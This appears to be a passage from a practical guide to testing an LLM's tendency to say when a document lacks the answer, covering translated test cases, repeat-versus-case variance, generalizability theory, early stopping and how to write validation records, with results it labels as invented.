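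The test can also create a gap in performance between languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that several models did worse on maths problems in other languages than in English. They also found translation errors in the standard test and inconsistencies in how answers were extracted from replies. They report that the gap "mostly disappears" once both problems are addressed.

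In the joint exercise, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and another language came from real differences in the replies rather than from differences between human reviewers. Badly translated prompts could have caused some of those differences in the replies.

### Four causes of a language effect

| Cause | What it could look like in the soup test (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model | The Polish request is correct, but the model replies "three to four days" |
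| Translation | The Polish question asks how long to cool the soup |
| Scorer | The Polish reply is correct, but the scorer fails it |
| Local relevance | The case doesn't fit local products, habits or laws |

Translation errors can be very small. In the joint exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy". *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives more examples from a widely used test. A French translation turned a boy with breast growth into a female patient, which changes the diagnosis. A Danish one turned 200 acres into 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. In Slovenian, two answer options became identical.

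Translating a question and its possible answers separately can also give the answer away, because grammatical gender may reveal which one fits (*Recovered in Translation*, 2026). The soup developer should therefore have her instruction, document and question translated together.

A translation can be accurate and still not fit local law or practice. The Canadian team reviewed Cantonese replies about copyright, including replies to prompts that treated copying a T. S. Eliot poem as a violation. Copyright in his work expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so helping with the request was legal there. Similarly, a Polish translation of an English tenancy agreement may contain terms that no Polish tenant would see.

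Ready-made tests are of limited help in studying the soup behaviour. Many translated question-answering tests leave out questions that have no answer in the text, according to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025).

The closest evidence comes from *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), which tested in English, French and Greek whether models point out that a maths problem is unsolvable. With a prompt meant to make them aware of such problems, multilingual models identified them at similar rates in all three languages. But they wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French than in English, and more still in Greek. Models specially adapted to French or Greek rejected the most problems in that language, whether solvable or not. A test with only unsolvable problems would have missed these wrong rejections, so the soup developer needs her control cases in every language.

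### Separating the causes

1. Write the scoring rule before translating anything. Score the content and the language of each reply separately, so that a correct answer in English doesn't look like an invented storage time.

2. Get two independent translations of each case. If they differ in meaning, go back to the original. Translate directly from it, because the Telugu prompts in the joint exercise that came from Japanese by way of English could contain mistakes from both steps. Keep names and numbers unchanged.

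3. Ask a native speaker who hasn't seen the English version to read the case and write down the correct reply. Also ask whether people there would have such a document and ask such a question. On *IndicSafe*, reviewers checked 720 translated prompts and replaced 28, or nearly 4%. At that rate, about 200 of the 5,280 unchecked prompts would also need replacing.

4. Repeat the English cases at the same temperature, as in the test of wordings. The language effect is how far agreement between English and the other language falls below agreement between the two English runs. A translation is also a new wording, so an English paraphrase makes a useful second baseline.

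5. Have people score a random sample of passes and failures in each language, without seeing the scorer's verdicts. The Japanese team recommends hiding both these verdicts and the name of the model, which their own reviewers could see. If the scorer makes many mistakes, have people score everything.

6. Add a few documents originally written in the other language. If the model passes on translated documents but fails on these, the translated cases are not a good substitute for local ones.

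A gap that remains after these checks probably comes from the model, but it could still come from the local setup, so it helps to compare the token counts and why each response stopped as well.

### English, Polish and Latvian

The developer uses her 30 documents again, each with and without the answer. To see how much the checks matter, she starts with machine translations and uses a second model as the scorer, because she reads neither Polish nor Latvian. She sends every case once in each language and repeats the English set, which takes 240 calls and at least two hours and forty minutes. All the results are invented:

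| Run | Answer missing, passes out of 30 | Answer present, passes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| English, first run | 22 | 27 |
| English, repeat | 23 | 26 |
| Polish | 14 | 25 |
| Latvian | 24 | 12 |

From the first column alone, Polish looks unreliable and Latvian looks better than English. The developer then asks native speakers to score all 120 replies and, after that, to check the translations. They find three faulty questions in Polish and two in Latvian. In Polish, for example, the "notice" a tenant must give was translated as a public announcement. The developer corrects these questions and reruns both versions of each affected document, including those that had passed.

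| Stage | Polish, answer missing | Polish, answer present | Latvian, answer missing | Latvian, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's verdicts | 14 | 25 | 24 | 12 |
| Native speakers' verdicts | 20 | 25 | 23 | 14 |
| Corrected translations | 22 | 26 | 23 | 16 |

The Polish gap disappears once the scoring is corrected. Six of the apparent failures were correct replies that began by describing the document, and the scorer missed the denial that came later. Her two English runs agreed on 52 of 60 cases (87%), and the first English run agreed with the corrected Polish run on 51 (85%). The language effect is therefore less than two points, which is too small to distinguish from chance here.

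The model still did worse in Latvian. Compared with the first English run, 12 cases with an answer present changed from pass to fail, and only one changed from fail to pass. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The two runs agreed on 38 of all 60 cases (63%), which gives a language effect of 23 points. The token counts show that every document fitted, so Ollama hadn't cut the answers out of the documents.

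She also tries ten documents originally written in Latvian, all of which contain the answer. The model passes on five. If its pass rate were 90%, as in the first English run, it would pass on five or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. The translated documents are therefore unlikely to be the main problem, and she doesn't offer Latvian yet.

One possible remedy is to translate each Latvian request into English and the reply back into Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that this made an 8B model's replies more fluent and correct in low-resource languages. But translation adds two steps at which a number or a "not" could be lost, so she would have to test the whole process as a new setup.

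### An English document and a Polish question

Some of her Polish users live in Ireland and will ask questions in Polish about tenancy agreements written in English. The instruction, the document and the question can each be in either language, which gives eight combinations. Results from all-English and all-Polish requests don't cover the other six.

Mixing languages can make a task harder. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) used questions that required information from two documents. When the documents or questions were in several languages, the models more often got an intermediate step wrong but still gave the correct final answer. They used the document for that step but had trouble answering the question about it. A correct final answer was therefore weaker evidence that the model had understood both documents.

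The developer changes one part at a time, using the corrected Polish cases and the matching English documents. Native speakers score the replies, and these results are invented too:

| Instruction | Document | Question | Answer missing, passes out of 30 | Answer present, passes out of 30 | Replies in Polish, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Polish | Polish | 22 | 26 | 60 |
| English | Polish | Polish | 21 | 26 | 57 |
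| English | English | Polish | 21 | 25 | 34 |

The content of the replies is about as reliable in all three settings, but 26 of the 60 replies to Polish questions about English documents weren't in Polish. The larger drop came when the document changed, so translating only the instruction might not fix the reply language.

She could add "Reply in the language of the question" to her instruction. The Singapore team suggests a similar line asking the model to respond in Malay. But Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that forcing a smaller model to keep to one language can make it less safe. The extra line might also weaken the behaviour she is testing, so she would rerun all the cases with it, including the English ones.

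## Planning a small test across all five conditions

If the soup developer used one document for each of the five subjects, the 25-hour test of every combination would cover only five documents. A much smaller test with more documents and fewer repeats can support stronger conclusions.

### More cases or more repeats

The formula that favoured ten documents over ten repeats of one document works for larger tests too. If she draws N cases at random and sends each one R times, the variance of the average result is

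Var = (σ² + w/R)/N.

Its square root is the standard error, roughly how far the average tends to be from the true pass rate for all such cases.

The between-case variance, σ², is the average squared distance between each case's pass rate and the overall pass rate. The within-case variance, w, is the average of p(1 − p) over the cases, where p is a case's pass rate. The value of p(1 − p) is 0 for a case that always passes or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a case that passes half the time.

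Take σ² = 0.12 and w = 0.04 (both invented). These values would fit 100 documents of which 72 always pass, 12 always fail and 16 pass half the time, for an overall pass rate of 80%. The developer can divide 240 calls in several ways:

| Cases | Repeats of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 0.35 |
| 24 | 10 | 0.072 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.041 |
| 240 | 1 | 0.026 |

Adding repeats reduces only w/R, while adding new cases reduces both terms. In the first row, w/R is almost zero but σ² is not reduced, so the result would typically be about 35 points from the pass rate for documents in general.

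If she cares only about the documents in her test, the choice of cases adds no uncertainty, so σ² drops out and the standard error is √(w/(NR)), or about 0.013 however she divides the calls. NIST makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on all similar questions.

### How much repeats can add

Zhou and colleagues ran each of 99 programming problems five times, and their results provide real values for both variances. The summary figures cover 14 of the 16 models because the other two had inconsistent settings.

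Even unlimited repeats can't reduce the variance below σ²/N. Compared with one run per problem, they can reduce it by a factor of at most

1 + w/σ².

For the median model, this was 1.34. The width of a confidence interval depends on its square root, so unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by at most 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. For the model with the most variation between runs, the limit was 23%.

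Zhou and colleagues also show what goes wrong when testers pool all the runs and treat them as independent. Each model had 495 runs with the more detailed prompt, and the table gives the width of three 95% intervals in percentage points:

| Model | Average pass rate | All runs pooled | For new problems | For the same 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
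| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

Pooling all 495 runs, five on each of 99 problems, typically gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems. Runs of the same problem mostly agree, so for the median model, the 495 runs contain only about as much information about new problems as 124 independent runs. For the same 99 problems, the pooled interval was typically about twice as wide as it should be, because pooling counts differences in difficulty between problems as random variation between runs. With intervals suited to new problems, the data couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

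At a temperature above the 0.3 they used, w would probably be larger and repeats more useful. Most of the problems were either easy or very hard for a given model, and a test with more problems of medium difficulty would have a larger w and a smaller σ². The problems were also the most recent ones on a website, not a random sample of programming tasks. The soup developer, who works at 0.7, has to measure her own w and σ².

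### Why some repeats are still necessary

One run per case can't show whether a failure is permanent or occasional. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate of w and σ².

The soup developer can estimate w and σ² from data she already has. She ran her 60 English cases twice, and 45 passed both times, 7 failed both times and 8 changed. With two runs per case, w is half the share of cases that changed, or about 0.067. The variance of the 60 two-run averages is 0.118, but part of that is variation between runs. Subtracting w/2 to remove that part leaves a σ² of about 0.085. With these values, the four ways of dividing 240 calls keep the same order, and running 240 different cases is still the most precise.

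But 240 cases may be too many to write. Zhou and colleagues include this cost in a formula for the best number of repeats:

R* = √((w/σ²) × (cost of a new case/cost of a call)).

If a new case takes her ten minutes to write and a call takes forty seconds, writing a case takes as long as 15 calls. With the round values of 0.04 and 0.12, R* is √5, or about 2.2, so she would write fewer cases and send each one twice. Cases she has already written take no extra writing time, so the formula implies a single call for each of them.

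No fixed number of repeats suits every test. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how consistently models recommend brands, and at first proposed standard numbers of runs. A corrected version withdrew them because some of the results had come from synthetic data. In the corrected figures, five runs per question distinguished very reliably between 250 different questions (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but not between five versions of one question (0.27). The replacement is a rule that uses a pilot, a small test run before the main one:

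n = 4 × w/σ².

This is the number of runs at which reliability reaches 0.8. With the round values, the rule gives 1.3, so two runs would be enough to tell the soup developer's easy documents from her difficult ones. Żatuchin works for a company that sells such audits, and all the data are about brands, so the rule is more useful than the numbers.

She doesn't have to repeat every case. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate the average result of 4,400 planned runs, five for each of 880 programming tasks, from only 1,100 runs. They run every task once and use the other 220 runs to run randomly chosen tasks a second time. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the skipped runs probably wouldn't have changed the average much. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals than drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, with a median reduction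 of 30.6%. These intervals cover only the planned runs of those 880 tasks, so they don't include the uncertainty about new tasks.

A tester has to choose which tasks to repeat before seeing the results. If the soup developer repeated only the tasks the model failed, it would pass some of them the second time, but she would not find out which of its earlier passes were luck.

### Splitting the variation by source

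Wordings, scorers and other conditions also add variation. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, extends the formula to all of them. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, calls each of these a facet, meaning "a set of similar conditions of measurement". In an essay test, the essay topics are one facet and the people who mark the essays are another.

In this method, the tester first varies several facets together in a pilot and estimates how much variation comes from each. She then uses those estimates to predict the precision of designs she hasn't run yet.

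Suppose the developer has five styles of request that suit any document, such as putting the question first or writing it as a few keywords. A pilot splits the variation like this (the values are invented):

- 0.10 from cases that are easier or harder in every style
- 0.01 from styles that work better or worse on every case
- 0.02 from particular styles that cause trouble on particular cases
- 0.04 from repeats

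To predict the variance of the average, she divides each value by the number of different things of that kind in the design. For 240 cases and five styles, with one style drawn at random for each case, this gives

0.10/240 + 0.01/5 + 0.02/240 + 0.04/240 = 0.0027.

| Design with 240 calls | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 240 cases, all in the same style | 0.103 |
| 48 cases, each in all five styles | 0.066 |
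| 240 cases, each in one of five styles | 0.052 |
| 240 cases, each in one of twenty styles | 0.034 |

The design in the first row had a standard error of 0.026 in the earlier table. That figure was correct for the one style she tested, but it left out the uncertainty about other styles. Adding more cases in that style can't bring the standard error for all styles below 0.10, whereas varying the style across cases halves that error with no extra calls.

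In *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, Brennan (2017) calls this "the problem of one". When every pupil writes on the same topic, nobody can tell good writers from pupils who happen to do well on that topic. Testing more pupils doesn't help, and neither does repeating the study with a different single topic each time. A small extra study can separate the two effects, at least roughly, if the same pupils write on two or more topics. The soup developer's first call had this problem in every condition.

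*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies the method to language models, and in two of its tests the pilot led to quite different plans.

| Test | Largest source of variation in the average | What the pilot recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | The questions (80%) | More questions first, then more wordings |
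| Safety of replies, scored by other models | The choice of scoring model (44%) | More scoring models |

In the first test, for the same number of calls, a tester who sent each question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as one who followed the pilot. In the second test, using three wordings and three scoring models instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three scoring models and eight repeats would have reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

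A faulty wording can spoil a pilot. One version of the multiple-choice prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many replies were cut off before they gave a letter. Differences between wordings explained 2.7% of the variation without that version, but would have explained 70% if it had been included and the cut-off replies counted as wrong.

The predictions also depend on which cases, wordings and models are in the pilot, a problem that *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) notes from earlier research on search engines. The developer can use the predictions to choose between very different designs, but not between 50 cases and 55.

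### Which results to average

A facet can be random or fixed, like the effects that Clark described. An online guide also called *Generalizability Theory* says the tester can average a fixed facet's conditions if the average makes sense, or analyse each condition separately if it doesn't.

| Condition | Type | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Random | The average |
| Cases within a domain | Random | The average and the number of cases |
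| Wordings | Random | The average and the worst wording |
| Domains she promises | Fixed | Each one separately |
| Models | Fixed | Each one separately |
| Languages | Fixed | Each one separately |

It makes sense to average results across wordings that ask for the same thing, because any user might use any of them. An average across languages hides the rate each user gets. In her corrected results, the model passed 82% of all English cases, 80% of the Polish ones and 65% of the Latvian ones. The average is 76%, but a Latvian user always gets the Latvian rate. Averaging across models has the same problem, because each user runs only one of them.

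The cases within a fixed domain can still be treated as random. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) studies a writing test that always has the same two types of task but uses new tasks each time. It treats the types as fixed and the tasks as random, and estimates the variation separately for each type. The developer's three domains correspond to the task types, and the documents within them to the tasks.

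### Why combinations need their own tests

So far she has mostly changed one condition at a time. This is a good way to find out which conditions matter, but the effects don't always add up. Suppose the pass rates are as follows (all invented):

| | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | 90% | 85% |
| 4-bit copy | 85% | 50% |

If she had tested only the first three combinations, she would have seen that Polish and the 4-bit copy each lowered the score by five points, and might have expected 80% for both together. The actual score was 30 points lower because of an interaction, an effect that appears only when particular conditions are combined, possibly because rounding the weights does more damage to what the model learned from a small amount of Polish text. She can't calculate the interaction from the other three results, so she has to test every combination that she promises to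 users.

Interactions can also limit what more cases can show. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 scores that models gave to other models' replies. Some scoring models consistently favoured particular systems, and adding questions could not average this out when there was only one scoring model. On one popular test, two scoring models with 30 questions were as reliable as one with 77 questions. At a slightly higher reliability target, one scoring model could not be reliable enough with any number of questions. The effect nearly disappeared when the scoring model compared two replies instead of rating each one. If the soup developer uses a second model to compare her 8-bit and 4-bit copies, she should therefore have a person or another model score some of the same replies.

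With only one run per combination, she also can't separate an interaction from chance. Anand ran each score three times, but at first 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the online service was returning stored replies, which made the variation between runs appear to be zero. If a pilot shows no variation at all, that is a reason to check that the repeats were new calls.

### Stopping before the end

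The developer can stop a test early if the model is clearly failing. Stopping early may mean rejecting a good model that started badly, but it can't lead to approving a bad one if approval requires the full test.

Stopping early because the results look good is riskier. The usual 95% interval is valid only for a number of calls chosen in advance, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a model's pass rate is exactly 50%, and a tester calculates the exact lower bound after every call, stopping as soon as the bound rises above 50%. She will wrongly stop within 20 calls about 10% of the time, which is twice the stated risk, and the risk grows if she allows more calls.

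Some confidence intervals stay valid however often the tester checks the results. *CELEUS* (2026) used one and reached its target precision with 54 to 62% fewer samples than the methods it was compared with. For a small test, it is simpler to plan a few checks and divide the 5% risk between them. With three checks, each bound needs 98.3% confidence, so the lower bound after 20 passes in a row is 81% instead of 86%.

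In *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Pilditch (2026) tested a program that ends a test once its estimate is precise enough. In nine tests planned with about 2,000 calls each, it would have saved 57 to 97% of the calls while changing the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method requires a random order, because a test that begins with the easy cases would stop too soon. It also stops less readily when a model almost never succeeds, since one rare success can be important. The soup developer is worried about rare failures, so she would have to reverse the scores and count each failure as 1 to get the same protection.

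### Three tests for the soup assistant

The developer's model has a new release, which counts as untested under her own rule. She can choose between three tests, each with a temperature of 0.7, a random order, a mix of easy and borderline documents, and a randomly chosen request style for each case.

| | 10 calls | 60 calls | 240 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 40 seconds per call | 7 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
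| Domains | Household | Household, medical, legal | Household, medical, legal |
| Models and languages | 8-bit copy, English | 8-bit copy, English | 8-bit and 4-bit copies, each in English and Polish |
| Cases without the answer | 8 | 10 per domain | 12 per domain |
| Cases with the answer | 2 | 6 per domain | 6 per domain |
| Second runs | None | 12 | 24 |
| Lower bound if every case without the answer passes | 69% | 74% for each domain | 78% for each domain, copy and language |

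Ten calls can show whether the new release is worth more of her time. If everything passes, she can claim a pass rate of at least 69% on household documents in English that don't contain the answer. She can't claim anything about other domains or variation between runs. The two cases with the answer are included to catch a model that always denies that the answer is there. She stops at the second failure, because a model that passes 60% of the time would fail at least twice in about 95% of such tests, while one that passes 95% of the time would fail that often in only about 9%.

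**Sixty calls** can support a separate statement about each domain, again only for one copy and one language. She uses her existing documents and writes nothing new. The 12 second runs are only a rough check on whether verdicts change between runs. Even if all 12 pairs agree, the verdict could still change in as many as 22% of cases. She drops a domain after its third failure among the ten cases without the answer. This rule would drop a domain about 7% of the time if the model's pass rate were 90%, and about 95% of the time if it were 50%.

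She can cover everything she plans to offer with 240 calls, which allows 18 cases and repeat runs of two of them for each of the 12 combinations of domain, copy and language. She needs two more documents per domain, and checked Polish translations of all the cases. Because every copy and language gets the same cases, difficult documents affect both sides of a comparison equally. With the round values from the start and no interaction, the standard error of the difference between English and Polish for one copy is 0.038, compared with 0.077 if each language had different documents.

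If each of the twelve lower bounds has a 5% risk of being too high and the results are independent, the chance that at least one is too high can reach 46%. To be 95% sure of all twelve together, she divides the 5% risk by 12, which lowers the bound after 12 passes from 78% to 63%. If she needs to promise more than 63% for medicine leaflets, she should use more medical documents and fewer combinations.

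She can drop a copy in one language at any point if it is clearly failing. To approve one early, she plans checks after 12, 24 and 36 cases without the answer, with equal numbers from each domain. If the first 24 all pass, the lower bound is 84%, and she can stop there if that is high enough and she only needs an average over the three domains. Each domain would then have only eight such cases and a lower bound of 60%, so she has to finish the test before making separate promises about medicine or tenancy agreements.

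## Writing the limits into the validation record

The project's record still contains the soup developer's first entry: "Questions the document does not answer: validated on a live model." She has since seen the model guess at missing details in medicine leaflets and overlook answers in Latvian documents. Neither failure is in the record, so a colleague who opens it next year will probably take the entry as permission to use the assistant for everything.

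### The twelve fields

| Field | What to write | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and passing criterion | The rule for a pass, and when the tester wrote it | Changing the rule after reading the replies |
| Exact request | The complete text that reached the model | A shortened document, or a reader who assumes a different wording |
| Model artefact | All seven parts of the model's identity, with file hashes | Another file with the same name |
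| Engine and settings | Engine version, hardware and every sampling setting | Defaults that nobody chose |
| Date | The first and last day of the test | Treating an old result as current |
| Calls attempted and kept | Calls planned, sent and counted, with a reason for each difference | Silent retries and discarded failures |
| Scorer | Who or what judged the replies, and who checked the verdicts | Mistaking scoring errors for the model's behaviour |
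| Raw output | Every reply in full | Verdicts that nobody can check |
| Result | Passes and calls for each condition, with the lower bound | An average that hides a weak condition |
| Claim | One or two sentences about what follows from the result | Readers drawing a wider conclusion of their own |
| Conditions not tested | Conditions that a reader might assume the test covered | Mistaking a gap for a pass |
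| Events that void the result | Changes after which the claim no longer applies | Using the result for a different setup |

The developer fills in the first field before the test and takes most of the next three from the setup checklist. For models that testers run themselves, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the engine and its version, the exact model file and number format, the hardware, the decoding settings, how the chat template was handled, and optimisations such as caching. These details matter for safety tests as well as maths scores. In one of their tests, a model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

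A link to the code isn't a reliable substitute. Among 6,098 papers with a GitHub repository, the same researchers found 460 whose repository no longer existed, was empty or contained only documentation. Only 3,860 repositories specified the software environment.

The count of calls also needs some explanation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which government bodies published in July 2026, advises testers to tag each log with the purpose of the run, such as debugging, development or final testing. Without these tags, the colleague might count the calls the developer made while choosing her instruction as evidence of how well it works.

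The Network also wants testers to keep full logs from the tested model and from any model that scores it. The developer's scorer marked six correct Polish replies as failures, and native speakers could correct the verdicts because she had saved the text.

### How to write the claim

A claim needs one sentence about what happened and one about what follows from it:

> The 8-bit copy pointed out that the answer was missing in 10 of 10 English household documents. If these documents are typical of the ones users will bring, it does so at least 74% of the time (95% confidence).

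The first sentence is in the past tense because the test is over. In the present tense, "The model points out missing answers" would be a claim about every future call. The "if" in the second sentence marks the assumption most likely to be wrong, so a colleague who knows that users mostly bring long contracts can see that the 74% doesn't apply to them.

The claim should also fit the intended use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system whose work a person checks, but not for one that works alone. Nobody checks the soup assistant's replies before users read them, so the developer can't assume someone will catch its mistakes.

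The table rewrites five common overstatements, using the invented results from earlier tests.

| Overstatement | Evidence | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| "The model refuses" | One call about the soup recipe | "The model pointed out once that the recipe gives no storage time. It can do this, but we don't know how often it does." |
| "Works in all languages" | 60 requests each in English, Polish and Latvian | "The model passed 49 of 60 requests in English, 48 in Polish and 39 in Latvian. We tested no other language." |
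| "Stable" | Ten identical requests with different seeds | "One request about the soup recipe passed nine times out of ten at temperature 0.7. Its pass rate is at least 61%." |
| "Validated" | 60 English requests in three domains | "The model pointed out the missing answer in 9 of 10 household documents. It failed four of five borderline medical cases, so we don't offer it for medicine leaflets." |
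| "No failures found" | Five calls with "How long can I keep this soup in the fridge?" | "All five calls with this wording passed, so its failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Another wording failed four times out of five." |

"The model refuses" would also describe a model that refuses every question. "Stable" is unclear unless the tester says what she varied, because it could refer to ten different seeds or fifty copies of one greedy reply. "No failures found" is the hardest to object to because it is true, but it would also be true of a test that made no calls.

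### Two complete records

The first record covers the developer's original call. The model's name, the dates, the file names and everything else in both records are invented.

| Field | Record after one call |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and passing criterion | If the document lacks the answer, the reply points that out and gives no answer from elsewhere. Rule written before the call. |
| Exact request | Instruction, lentil soup recipe and "How many days does the soup keep in the refrigerator?", all in English. Messages in soup-01.txt. I did not save the text after the chat template. |
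| Model artefact | Example-8B chat, release 1, 8-bit copy, template from the same download. File hash in soup-01.txt. |
| Engine and settings | Ollama, version not noted, on an old laptop. Temperature 0.7, seed 42, defaults for everything else. |
| Date | 2 February 2026 |
| Calls attempted and kept | 1 sent, 1 kept |
| Scorer | I read the reply myself. |
| Raw output | "The recipe does not say how long the soup keeps." |
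| Result | 1 pass in 1 call, lower bound 5% |
| Claim | The model can point out that this recipe gives no storage time, and my program can get a reply from it. I don't know how often it passes. |
| Conditions not tested | Repeats, other wordings, other documents, documents that contain the answer, other models or copies, other languages |
| Events that void the result | Any change to the model file, template, instruction, engine or settings. A new call takes forty seconds. |

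The gaps the developer admits to in the exact request, engine and settings are useful information. If she had guessed the engine's version afterwards, a colleague might spend a day trying to reproduce a setup that never existed.

The second record covers the 60-call design with the model's new release. Before the test, the developer decided to offer a domain if the model passed all ten cases without the answer and at least five of the six cases with it. She would drop a domain after the third failure on a case without the answer, and test more cases if the result fell between these two limits.

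| Field | Record after the 60-call test |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and passing criterion | The same rule for documents without the answer. If the document contains the answer, the reply gives it. Rules for offering and dropping domains saved on 8 June. |
| Exact request | 48 cases in English, each in one of five request styles chosen at random. Full text after the chat template in requests-60. |
| Model artefact | Example-8B chat, release 2, 8-bit copy, weights running in FP16. Quantisation method and hashes of the model and template in setup-60. |
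| Engine and settings | Ollama 0.13.5 on the same laptop. Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, repetition penalty 1.0, context 8,192 tokens, replies up to 200 tokens, cache active. Seeds and order of calls in setup-60. |
| Date | 9 June 2026 |
| Calls attempted and kept | 60 planned, 55 sent, 54 kept. One call returned an error without text, so I sent it again. I cancelled the last six medical calls after the third failure. |
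| Scorer | I read every reply. A colleague scored 20 of them without seeing my verdicts and agreed on all 20. |
| Raw output | All replies and the error in replies-60. Every document fitted, and no reply reached the length limit. |
| Result, answer missing | Household 10 of 10 (lower bound 74%), legal 9 of 10 (61%), medical 5 of 8 |
| Result, answer present | Household 6 of 6 (lower bound 61%), legal 4 of 6 (27%), medical 4 of 4 (47%) |
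| Result, second runs | Same verdict in 9 of 10 cases. One legal case changed from pass to fail. |
| Claim | If my household documents are typical, the model points out a missing answer in at least 74% of them (95% confidence). Legal: inconclusive. Medical: failed, don't offer. |
| Conditions not tested | For this release: the 4-bit copy, Polish, Latvian, mixed languages, other domains, documents over four pages, follow-up questions |
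| Events that void the result | A new model file, template or instruction, or new sampling settings. An engine update suspends the result until I have checked it. |

The result has three rows so that a reader doesn't mistake the second runs for new cases. Each lower bound has 95% confidence on its own. To be 95% confident that the household, legal and medical bounds for missing answers all hold, the developer would have to lower the household bound from 74% to 66%.

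### Not tested, inconclusive or failed

Polish, tenancy agreements and medicine leaflets are all limits in the second record, but the developer needs to do something different about each.

She hasn't tested the new release in Polish, so any pass rate is still possible. The old release did about as well in Polish as in English, which is a reason to run the test soon, not to skip it.

The legal result is inconclusive because nine passes out of ten are compatible with pass rates from 61% to over 99%. The model could be excellent or much too unreliable, and more documents would help to settle which. Treating "inconclusive" as a weak pass assumes that the missing evidence would be favourable.

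The medicine leaflet domain met the condition for being dropped at its third failure, and five passes in eight put the upper bound on its pass rate at 89%. More calls to the same model would only measure more precisely a problem she already knows about. She has to change something, such as the instruction or the model, and then start a new test.

She can tell "inconclusive" from "failed" only because she set her rules in advance. Otherwise she could describe any disappointing result as a reason for more testing.

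A general disclaimer such as "Language models make mistakes, and results may vary" hides all these differences. It would fit both records, even though one is based on 53 more calls than the other. It also gives the reader nothing to act on. A colleague who reads "Failed on medicine leaflets" knows which button to remove from the app, and someone can retest that limit and delete the note once it is no longer true.

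The developer can also record uncertainty that the statistics leave out. According to the comment from Princeton University, the NIST draft acknowledges that an analysis may not account for factors such as the format of the prompt. In her record, the developer can state that most cases ran in only one request style, so she may have missed a style that causes trouble on a particular document.

A one-line general warning at the end can still be useful for problems nobody thought of, but it can't replace a description of the problems the tester found.

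### When a result expires

| Event | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| New model file, quantisation method or chat template | Starts a new record with new calls |
| New instruction or sampling settings | Starts a new record, without the cases she used to choose the change |
| Engine or driver update | Compares new replies at temperature 0 with saved ones, and checks every setting |
| New scorer or passing rule | Scores the saved replies again, without new calls |
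| New domain, language or group of users | Keeps the old claim and lists the new condition as not tested |
| Reports of wrong answers from users | Tests a random sample of recent requests |

The check after an engine update works only if she saved greedy (temperature 0) replies to the same cases beforehand. If every reply is identical, she has good evidence that the update didn't affect the weights, the template or the arithmetic. But the top-p threshold has no effect at temperature 0, so she would miss a change to its default unless she also compared the settings.

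One wrong answer reported by a user doesn't contradict a claimed pass rate of "at least 74%", and complaints are a poor measure of that rate because users rarely write in about correct answers. A random sample of recent household requests would show whether the rate has fallen.

Because hosted models can change without notice, Pape and colleagues recommend repeating important tests of them and treating the results as time-dependent, so the record should give the claim an expiry date. The Network suggests comparing a small set of results with the model developer's published scores to catch a model running in a degraded state. A private test like the soup example has no published scores, so the soup developer's own saved results are the better comparison.

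A new release needs new calls even if it scores higher on public tests. The Princeton University researchers studied 14 models in more than 500 test runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers' combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability barely improved. They call these findings preliminary, and they use the comment to promote their own way of measuring reliability. They tested agents, whose tasks take many more steps than a question about soup.

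### What official guidance covers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and cover three stages: choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. No final version seems to have appeared, and the Network's guidance from July still links to the January draft. A search for a final version may also need the name CAISSI, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses for NIST's AI centre, called CAISI when it released the draft.

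The draft's last stage is the most relevant to the soup developer's problem. It includes advice on uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. The Princeton University researchers support this advice but want an explicit warning against presenting a single run as proof of a reliable capability. They also want testers to report how much each task's result varies between runs, which is why the developer's record includes second runs.

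The Network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It covers the model version, settings, logs, scoring checks and uncertainty in detail, but not how to interpret results. It also leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The soup test is a small propensity evaluation with cases the developer wrote herself. She can use the guidance to fill in the first nine fields of her record, but not to decide what to claim.

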